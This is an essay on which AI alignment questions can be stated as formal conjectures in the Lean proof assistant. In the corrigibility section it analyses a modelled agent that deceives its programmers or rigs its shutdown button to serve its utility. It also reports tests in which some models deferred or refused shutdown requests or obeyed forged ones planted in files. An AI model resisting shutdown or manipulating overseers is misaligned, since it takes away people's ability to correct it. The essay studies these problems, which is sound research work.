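# Alignment questions that resist statement as formal conjectures

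## What a formal conjecture is and why alignment researchers want them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in untested situations. Some of its questions are mathematical or nearly so, and many researchers want to state them as formal conjectures. A formal conjecture is an unproved statement whose terms are all defined in a formal language, so that a computer can check a proof or refutation of it. A program that does this checking is called a proof assistant, and replacing an informal question with a statement in its language is called formalization. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts its shared library, Mathlib, at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000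 definitions, all of which a new proof can use.

### A small example

Here is a complete piece of formal mathematics, in Lean's notation. It proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
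```

The first line defines "even": a natural number n is even when some natural number k satisfies n = k + k. The formal statement follows and ends at the second `:=`. For all natural numbers m and n, it assumes that both are even (the hypotheses `hm` and `hn`) and concludes that m + n is even. The last three lines are the proof, which takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b and gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. A routine named `omega` does the remaining arithmetic. Replacing the proof with Lean's placeholder `sorry` would give the code the shape of a formal conjecture, which has definitions and a statement but no proof.

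Every proof also rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: propositions that imply each other are equal, related elements become equal in a quotient, and a version of the axiom of choice holds. A dishonest or careless author could add a fourth that asserts the desired conclusion. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark of open problems for language models, therefore accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond the standard three, and it rejects any proof that depends on another axiom, including `sorry`.

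Every proof in Lean must pass a check by a small program called the kernel. A routine like `omega` can have bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Kernels can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them, and recommends running important proofs through several checkers written by different people.

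When all of this goes well, the checker guarantees that the proof establishes exactly this statement from exactly these definitions and axioms. It cannot check whether the statement captures the question its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a deliberately incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement, but its natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. This is a misformalization, a formal statement that the proof assistant accepts but that does not express what its author meant.

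People would notice that mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the false statement. Errors that leave the statement provable are worse. If the definition of `IsEven` let k be a fraction, every natural number would count as even, and the theorem above would still have a valid proof but would no longer be about even numbers. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all".

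### What cheap proofs would buy

AI systems now produce formal proofs and new mathematics at a pace few would have expected two years ago. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that followed a known human argument. Hales recounts that the project generated 13 million lines in 11 days, while the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, reported that the best system had solved nine of ten problems and that each problem had been solved by at least one system. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

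The Riemann hypothesis had been a formal conjecture for some time before it was proved. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of it, so the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), could certify the proof within a day of its arrival. Experts had vetted the statement, two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several checkers passed the proof. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they could follow the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check that finished without errors on November 21, but his guide for human readers, 265 pages long the next day, still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

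Formal conjectures appeal to alignment researchers because a proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. An experiment on the small theorem above would check some pairs of even numbers, while the theorem covers every pair. Alignment researchers want that coverage because developers test a system in situations they control and then have to rely on it in situations they do not. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026, starts from this problem. Its founders want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to large tasks in the world. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Part of their point is that if AI agents are to do much of the research, somebody needs a filter that separates real progress from apparent progress, and proof is an unusually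 good one.

The filter matters more when the researcher is an AI whose work people have reason to doubt. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Persuasive writing has no effect on a proof checker's kernel. Adamczewski built his benchmark on the assumption that the model might cheat. The model works in one sealed environment, a second compiles its proof, and a third compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement. The proof can then be trusted equally whether or not the system that wrote it is trustworthy. Miranda divides the work accordingly, with the verifier checking the answer and a human checking the question.

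Language models can already settle some modest conjectures cheaply. Adamczewski took 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, all stated in Lean, and asked models to prove each conjecture or its negation, spending at most $50 on each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. Each success cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. With a limit of $200, the best model settled 44% of a random sample of 100, and models have improved since. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, and some may be misformalized, so the success rate does not carry over to famous problems. A statement can also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

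Researchers hope to write an alignment question as a formal conjecture, spend some money on computation, and get a proof or refutation that nobody has to take on trust. A refutation would also be welcome, because it is much better to learn that a safety scheme fails under its own assumptions before deployment than after. Resolution describes what a suitable statement might look like for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The goal would be to prove that such a method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, provided that training runs long enough on enough data. According to Resolution, research on heuristic arguments, which tries to reason mathematically about what a network has learned, has also been producing conjectures in complexity theory that specialists with no stake in alignment could work on.

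Resolution's founders note that guarantees of this type exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They intend to assume certain things about the training process and prove what follows, rather than prove such guarantees for neural networks. The result would be a conditional theorem, which has the form "if these premises hold, then this conclusion holds". They also expect their theories to be toy versions of reality, so an empirical test could always add something to a formal proof.

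### The shortage of statements

In mathematics, the supply of good statements has begun to determine what AI systems try to prove. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes one case. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left questions, some of them ambiguous, scattered over more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website and working out the most sensible version of each. His collection gave AI companies a ready-made benchmark. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The team attempted only problems that someone had already written in formal logic. Bloom's site still listed 652 open problems when the article appeared.

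Erdős problems tend to have short statements because they are mostly about whole numbers and graphs. In other fields, writing the statement alone can take a lot of work. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions. Alignment researchers often lack even an agreed definition to encode, whereas geometers agree on what the Hodge conjecture asserts and lack only the code. One project has nonetheless begun to formalize alignment mathematics in Lean.

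Resolution's founders remark in passing that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem from his own work that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it, and whose proof took a few pages once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and building the concepts that made it easy to state. He also quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who holds that nobody finds the right definitions "by pure thought" and that one has to come across a problem where progress requires a new concept. If alignment is similar, its researchers will have to develop definitions by working on particular problems, and cannot expect to settle them before they state conjectures.

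AI systems may be able to supply the statements as well as the proofs, but it is hard to tell how good they are at it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) regard finding conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proving things. But they wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure an AI's ability to do this, and they tested only proofs. The nine out of ten in the October batch was also for proofs. A month after the June paper, *MECA* (2026), which presents an agent for constructing conjectures, observed that recent AI work in mathematics had largely focused on targets supplied by humans, benchmarks or existing texts.

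*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (November 2026) includes a rubric that grades a conjecture from 1 to 3 on interest, ambition and need for new techniques, with a separate verdict on whether it is new. The rubric makes comparisons possible, but a score for interest (the lowest grade means that few would care) records somebody's judgement, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot confirm. Existing ways of measuring how well current AI systems generate conjectures are still poor.

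Bowkis and colleagues describe this difference using terms from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria: success is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples include proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good, as they do about the implications of a research paper. Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy along a spectrum. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can see whether a picture contains a bus without being able to write down the rule. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

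Alignment has unusually many fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues attribute to the lack of a direct measurement. A developer can measure a model's capability by running it on a benchmark, but cannot safely deploy a model to find out whether it would take a harmful action. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Giving a formal conjecture to a theorem prover makes the step in between well defined, but someone must still use judgement to choose the statement beforehand and to decide afterwards what the proof implies for a real system.

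Suppose a developer asks whether a model will stay honest once it is more capable than the people who check its work. A computer can't start working on a proof until someone has defined "honest" and "more capable" and described the model in terms a proof can use. Good definitions may exist that nobody has written down, or something about the question itself may prevent a formal statement. Before anyone pays for a proof, they need to know whether the question can be stated formally and, if not, why.

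## Sorting a question by why it resists formal statement

An alignment question usually resists formal statement because of a few particular words, and it is worth finding them before anyone opens Lean. To find them, write the question as a sentence with explicit quantifiers ("for every", "there is"), then list every quantifier and every term that still lacks a definition. The question about honesty becomes something like this:

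> For every model M that a training process can produce and every situation s in M's deployment, if M is more capable than its checkers in s, every statement M makes to them in s is honest.

In its original wording, the question left open how many models and situations it covered. Someone who has in mind most models and ordinary situations is asking something much easier than someone who means all of them, and the two may get opposite answers. The undefined terms are "training process", "situation", "more capable" and "honest". Put four questions to each item on the list:

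1. *Would people who agree on all the facts still disagree?* If so, the item has normative content, the part of a question that asks what is good or acceptable. A developer who relaxes "everything M tells them" to "nearly everything" has to pick a tolerable rate of dishonesty, and two people with the same evidence can pick different rates.
2. *Would they disagree about whether a new case falls under the word?* Then the word has open texture: its use so far does not settle the case. Suppose a model gives an accurate summary but leaves out a fact that it expects would change the reader's mind. Some people would call that honest.
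3. *Would only a measurement on a system that does not exist settle it?* Nobody can observe how a model behaves when it is better than its checkers at everything they check, if nobody has trained such a model.
4. *Does "for every" range over strategies nobody can list?* "Every situation" includes every trick that a user might try in order to make M lie.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the item only needs a definition. "Training process" is one example. Its definition would be tedious to write, but a mathematician can specify an update rule, a dataset and a source of randomness.

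Normative disputes and disputes over a word are easy to confuse, because both can continue after the facts are settled. Restating the question without the disputed word helps tell them apart. If one person calls the selective summary dishonest and another does not, both can be asked whether it was misleading by omission. If that settles the argument, they were disagreeing about the word "honest". If they agree on the answer but still argue about whether the model should have done it, the dispute is normative.

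### Temporary and principled resistance

A better definition would remove some of these obstacles but not others. The resistance is temporary if only a proof would be left to find once everyone working on the question had accepted a precise definition. The Hodge conjecture resisted formal statement in Lean in this temporary sense until somebody wrote the missing 10,000 lines. The resistance is principled if, even with an accepted definition, somebody would still have to make a choice, take a measurement or guess what an attacker will do.

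Normative questions resist formal statement in principle, because a definition of "acceptable risk" depends on a choice, and a person who would have chosen differently has no reason to treat the resulting theorem as an answer. Questions about future systems also resist it in principle, though that may change if somebody builds the system and measures it. Questions about adversaries can be partly formalized. A definition can specify a class of attackers and make a theorem about them possible, but real attackers may not belong to that class.

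Open texture is the difficult case because it is hard to know in advance whether a word will eventually get an exact definition. Mathematicians used the word "continuous" for a long time before they had one, and it then ended most of the arguments. For other words, every proposed definition soon turns out to have a counterexample that everyone accepts. A long record of failed definitions is some evidence that a word resists definition in principle, though "continuous" once had such a record too.

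### Six questions sorted

The first five questions in the table paraphrase open problems from *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The sixth comes from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to estimate from a network's weights how often it will behave catastrophically. Winer writes that ARC's plan needs, among other things, a function that scores how good outputs are. "Regret" is a technical term for how far an agent falls short of the best available policy.

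| Question | Items that resist | Why | What a definition could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a computable prior, favouring simple hypotheses, under which optimal planning and regret both take polynomial time to compute? | None, once someone picks a language for hypotheses | Only definitions are missing | Remove the resistance entirely |
| Can an oversight method abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret? | "Unsafe" | Normative, open texture | Make the theorem possible, with the set of unsafe questions as an input |
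| How fast do models forget safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and can a formula bound the rate? | "Safety constraints", "models" | Open texture; future systems, if later models count | Remove most of it: a fixed test can stand in for the constraints |
| At what scale does a statistic that signals concealed goals jump? | "Goal", "concealed", "scale" | Open texture, future systems | Fix the statistic, but not the place where it jumps |
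| Given limits on an adversary's power, how much harm can a system's mistakes cause? | "Power", "harm" | Adversary, normative | Permit a bound for one class of attackers and one scale of harm |
| Which function should score an AI's outputs as better or worse? | "Better" | Normative | Nothing: any function is easy to define, and the question is which one to use |

People could reasonably dispute some of these entries, especially those for "goal" and "concealed". The row on abstention suggests a trick worth trying early. A mathematician can replace "unsafe" with an arbitrary set of questions and try to prove the regret bound for every such set. A successful proof would hold however "unsafe" is defined, but a developer applying the theorem would still have to decide which questions are unsafe.

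The same approach helps less with "harm". UK AISI wants bounds that cover errors ranging from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommendation of a hundredfold overdose. A theorem can take any numerical scale of harm as input, but the severity of the worst case then depends almost entirely on the scale someone supplies.

### Would an AI accept being shut down?

Most alignment questions resist formal statement for several reasons at once. Shutdown is a good example because mathematicians have already removed part of the difficulty. Stated with quantifiers, the question is whether, for every AI system A, every situation s, and every shutdown request that an authorised person makes in s, A shuts down and has done nothing to stop that person from asking.

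*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models an agent that takes an action, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a final action. The agent chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U. The programmers have one function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into U so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N.

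The obvious combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does, but it can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, shutting down on request is worth 0, and the programmers press the button half the time. By deceiving them, the agent can cut the chance of a press to one in ten, though this lowers the value of normal work to 9. The agent deceives them because doing so has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for working normally. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, working normally has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, but the agent can get 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 by accepting the same loss to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent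 will give up some value to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to cause one if the reward is high enough.

They then examined a repair called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown reward. For each first action a₁ the correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁],

so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. With this correction the agent does shut down when it sees a press, and it will pay nothing to change the probability of one. But the algebra also shows that it chooses its first action exactly as if nobody would ever press the button. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery will therefore not accept even the slightest cost to make the machinery obey the shutdown command. It may also rig the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails. Just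 watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has always come up heads in the cases where the button stays unpressed, so the agent values the plan at 10.

This is about as good as formalization gets for an alignment question. A few pages of algebra showed that a plausible proposal failed under its own assumptions, without anyone having to build the agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the mathematics to a standard model of agents that act on incomplete information, where the options include a shutdown action and an action that overwrites the agent's own reward. It proves that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across that class of problems.

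The remaining parts of the question are harder to formalize. "Shut down" has open texture. Soares and colleagues assumed a predicate, Sh, that picks out the final actions that count as shutting down. Their theorems about the simple combination hold for any choice of Sh that at least one action satisfies, so the word drops out of the proof, as "unsafe" did. But for a real agent, someone has to decide which actions should count. An agent halfway through constructing a building could stop all its machinery at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or dismantle what it has built, which could keep parts of it running for days, and it isn't clear which it should do. "Manipulate" has the same problem. The proofs use a condition that picks out actions which sacrifice some utility to make a press of the button less likely, and Soares and colleagues warned that this condition is neither necessary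 nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent obey the button, and so reassures its programmers, satisfies the condition without manipulating anyone.

Other parts are normative, such as how much time and effort an agent should spend to keep itself easy to shut down. "Whatever it takes" is a poor answer, since the agent might spend all its resources checking its own off switch. Philosophers also disagree about what good shutdown behaviour is. Thornley asks for agents that try neither to cause nor to prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The two could agree on everything an agent did and why, and still disagree about whether it behaved well. Thorstad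 also limits the requirement to specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour, and someone has to choose which circumstances to specify.

Another question is whether future systems will resemble the agents in the theorems. Thorstad examines a theorem by Thornley in which an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about human wishes would object to defying a shutdown request, and that even an agent without that concern could take the request as a sign that carrying on is dangerous. He does not dispute the proof, but he doubts that the assumptions, together with what people infer from them, fit the systems that people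 worry about. A theorem prover cannot help settle whether they do.

Researchers can measure how today's models respond to shutdown requests, but whether some responses count as resistance depends on how the word is defined. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into 150 recordings of AI agents at work, using six wordings at ten positions in each recording, and gave the results to seven models. Over these 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on the three sources of recordings. Those figures depend on how the scoring rule treats borderline cases. The agents could choose to stop, defer or refuse, and deferring counted as non-compliance. On recordings of real developers' sessions, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that received a label came from models that agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but still selected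 "defer".

The word "authorised" makes the question harder to state formally because attackers can forge requests. In the main tests, an agent could check a cryptographic signature on the request. In a smaller set of runs without signatures, non-compliance by Anthropic's Fable 5 on one benchmark rose from 0% to 23.0%. Biyani and colleagues also hid unsigned requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The agents should have ignored these and carried on. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B in none, although Qwen had resisted genuine requests far more often. Any attacker can switch off an agent that obeys every request to shut down, so the "every" in the question has to exclude forgeries, and nobody can list all the ways to forge a request.

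### An attempt at a dozen problems at once

In August 2026 an alignment researcher tried to state about a dozen open problems, including corrigibility, as propositions that are either true or false, and to encode them in Lean with an AI model's help. Writing the propositions showed that "value learning" contains two questions, what the values are and whose values count. Corrigibility also contains two, because a system can preserve a correction process that somebody has already captured.

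The Lean versions had less content. The proposition for corrigibility reads, roughly, that for every system A, if A has correction integrity, then A preserves the correction operator. Lean accepts this as grammatical, but neither predicate has a mathematical definition. An English comment describes integrity as requiring a judge whom nobody has manipulated in a way that would invalidate later endorsement. The proposition is true if no system has correction integrity, and false if every system has it and none preserves the operator. The Lean code allows either interpretation, so a theorem prover cannot settle the proposition. The author had declared it as an axiom, so other proofs could use it, but Adamczewski's check for extra axioms would reject any proof that did.

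Some of the theorems did have proofs, and a commenter who read the code objected to those about debate as a training method. One theorem established that with a correct judge, the player defending the true answer wins a small finite game about formulas built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". The commenter pointed out that the judge could evaluate such a formula quickly without any debaters. Another theorem was supposed to be about how a judge's error leads to a false certificate, but it covered a single example in which both the judge and the outcome were wrong. A third amounted to trivial inequalities between integers named after debate terms.

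The author conceded most of this, agreeing that a judge who can score every simple statement does not need debate, that the single example should not have appeared as a general theorem about certification, and that the name of the theorem about integers was misleading. In the difficult part of debate theory, the judge has limited computing power and a debater can hide a flaw in a long argument. The code imported this part as a result instead of deriving it. However, the file with the finite game used no extra axioms, and the axioms elsewhere were meant as hypotheses for others to examine. The commenter thought that propositions that really captured the open problems could be important.

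The corrigibility axiom and the debate theorems fail in opposite ways. The axiom uses the hard concept, a judge whom nobody has manipulated, without defining it, so there was nothing to prove. The debate theorems, which concern a finite game, replace that concept with a table of right and wrong verdicts, which made the proofs easy by removing the difficulty. Anyone who asked the second of the four questions about the word "manipulated" would have expected trouble before writing any code.

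### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Specialists sometimes work on a definition for years and still cannot say whether they will find one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* begins with a diamond in a vault, cameras, and an AI model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The aim is to tell whether the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to explain why the model does well on ordinary data, and to raise an alarm whenever it does well on a new input for a different reason. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of ARC, they discussed the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would yield a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly".

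That definition is still missing. Winer wrote in June 2026 that the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and he could not begin to explain how it would work. He added that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" either. The term is usually explained as a prohibition on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

A conjecture would have to look something like this: for every network in some class and every set of training data, there is a fast algorithm that flags a new input exactly when the network does well on that input for a different reason than on the training data. "Network", "fast" and "does well" are easy to define, but "for a different reason" is not, and three things are missing from it.

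One question that resists formal statement is how to tell a good explanation of a network's behavior from a bad one. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan for finding mathematical conjectures in this area, collects candidate methods and their faults. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping each input for another that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, then measuring how well the network still performs. Suppose that a network must say whether a logical formula has a solution. In easy mode it guesses. In hard mode, where a wrong answer loses 20 points and a right one earns 10, it always abstains. If the test is given the false explanation that the network answers correctly in hard mode, it will often swap a hard formula for an easy one that has the same answer and that the network got right, then award hard-mode points for it. The false explanation then appears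 to account for a better performance than the network ever gave.

A definition would also need to specify how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. For a network that misbehaves on one in a billion inputs, "it behaves normally" is simpler than "it behaves normally with one exception", and almost as accurate. Detecting the misbehaviour depends on preferring the simpler explanation, so that the exception stands out as unexplained. But too strong a preference would also leave much harmless behaviour unexplained.

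The last gap is a plain case of open texture. Suppose a thief brings a tool that never appeared in training, and the AI saves the diamond by a method it has never used. People who know every detail of what the network computed could still disagree about whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. A detector that raised an alarm at every new kind of burglary would be useless.

Two narrower versions of the problem can be stated exactly, without the word "reason". In the first, a slow model is trusted, an anomaly is an input on which a faster model gives a different answer, and the task is to detect such inputs without running the slow model. The second is a game defined by ARC, in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on a secret trigger, and a defender has to recognise the trigger. According to *MAD Agenda*, there are results for decision trees and for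 classes of functions that are simple in a certain technical sense.

Experimenters do not need the general definition either, since they can plant an anomaly and see whether a detector finds it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to tell whether a failed detector missed the anomaly or was measuring something else.

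Many of Winer's colleagues still think mechanistic anomaly detection is possible, and they may be right that its resistance to formal statement is temporary. For now, somebody with a budget for proofs could spend it on the backdoor game. The general question needs people who will keep proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples.

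## Questions about what an AI ought to do

Specialists have looked for years for a definition of a mechanistic anomaly without finding one. Normative words cause a different kind of trouble, since anyone can define them in a line. Here is acceptable risk in Lean:

```
def Acceptable (risk : ℝ) : Prop := risk ≤ 1 / 1000
```

Suppose a developer proves that a model has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a serious accident this year, so it satisfies `Acceptable`. A critic who wants a limit of one in a million can check every step, find no mistake, and still object to the model's release. They disagree about how `Acceptable` should be defined, which the proof does not settle.

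The developer could also try to prove the limit from facts about accidents, benefits and what people want. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether such a proof is possible, and logicians can now state the obstacle fairly exactly.

### From "is" to "ought"

In 1739 David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

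In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to Hume's Law, the claim that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Pigden (2025) presents it in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ...", because any sentence A entails "A or B". If the either-or sentence is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, then it and another descriptive sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", together entail the normative conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

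In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell repairs the law by changing the test for a normative sentence. Her models contain a set of possible worlds, including the actual one, and a non-empty subset of them, the "superb" worlds, where everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that q" is true when q holds in every superb world. Choosing a different set of superb worlds changes the norms and nothing else. A sentence counts as normative if some such change can turn it from true to false.

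The repaired law is a theorem. Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion stays true under every change of norms in every model where the premises hold. If the exception does not apply, the premises are true in some model where a change of norms would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true after that change, so they do not entail the conclusion.

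The exception covers every case in which descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. The theorem shows that in these cases, given the facts, the conclusion would hold whatever the norms were, so the facts never support one set of norms over another. The inference from common tea-drinking to the either-or sentence is an example, since the sentence is then true whatever anyone ought to do. The inference to shooting New Zealanders is consistent with the law for a different reason. Its two premises are not descriptive when taken as a pair, because a change of norms can stop them from both being true.

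A more useful exception comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If q is impossible, it holds in no world, and therefore in no superb world, so q is not something that ought to be. A proof that no system can meet a requirement therefore shows that the requirement is not obligatory. Similarly, if a system could meet requirement A or requirement B but not both, at least one of them is not obligatory. The proof does not determine which, because the same facts are compatible with A holding in every superb world or with B doing so.

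Russell's models assume that norms are almost independent of facts, since any non-empty set of possible worlds can serve as the superb ones. A philosopher would reject some of these models if they thought that "this act causes pointless agony" partly means that nobody ought to do it. Russell points out that the barrier would still hold under a different logic that sorted sentences differently, though the sorting might be implausible. An older proof by Pigden doesn't use superb worlds. He argued that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, and that the same is true of "ought". His proof requires that "ought" not be a logical term, which Russell thinks is too restrictive.

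On either account, a theorem prover can derive a substantive conclusion about what an AI ought to do only if somebody supplies a norm. In alignment, people have to supply one in at least three situations: when two standards conflict, when someone must set a limit on risk, and when a system serves people who want different things.

### Two standards of fairness

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined a dispute in which two standards of fairness conflicted. The dispute was over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and the data supported both claims.

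Chouldechova showed that they were bound to come apart. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

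An example with 1,000 people in each of two groups shows why. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, where half reoffend, the tool correctly rates 400 of the 500 reoffenders as high risk. Those 400 make up 80% of the high-risk ratings, so the other 100 ratings go to people who do not reoffend, or 20% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In group B, where one person in five reoffends, the tool correctly rates 160 of the 200 reoffenders as high risk and wrongly gives the same rating to 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, or 5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B.

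Anyone who wants to remove that difference has to create another one. With the same two groups, the identity allows these combinations, among others:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR | 20% | 5% |
| FNR 20%, FPR 20% | PPV | 80% | 50% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR | 80% | 20% |

A formal statement of the conflict must assume that some high-risk ratings are wrong. This assumption is easy to forget because it holds for every real tool, but without it the false positive rate could be zero in every group, and the tool could meet all the standards at once. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

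When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate (FNR) for each group, so nobody can be obliged to build one that does. The theorem does not determine which of these standards to give up. A judge who has to act on a rating may want it to mean the same thing for everybody. A defendant who was never going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her theorem is good evidence for this. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no classifier, including a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a chatbot. If a filter has equal PPV and FNR in two countries, it will block a larger share of innocent users in the country where misuse is more common.

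### How much risk to accept

Alignment plans often contain a number that nobody has chosen. ARC hopes to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is "acceptably small", but improving the estimate would not determine what rate is acceptable.

In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly rating a reoffender low risk costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly rating a non-reoffender high risk. Call this ratio c. For a person who has probability q of reoffending, a low-risk rating has an expected cost of c × q and a high-risk rating has an expected cost of 1 − q. The high-risk rating therefore has the lower expected cost when q is above 1/(1 + c), which is about 28% if c is 2.6 and about 6% if c is 15.

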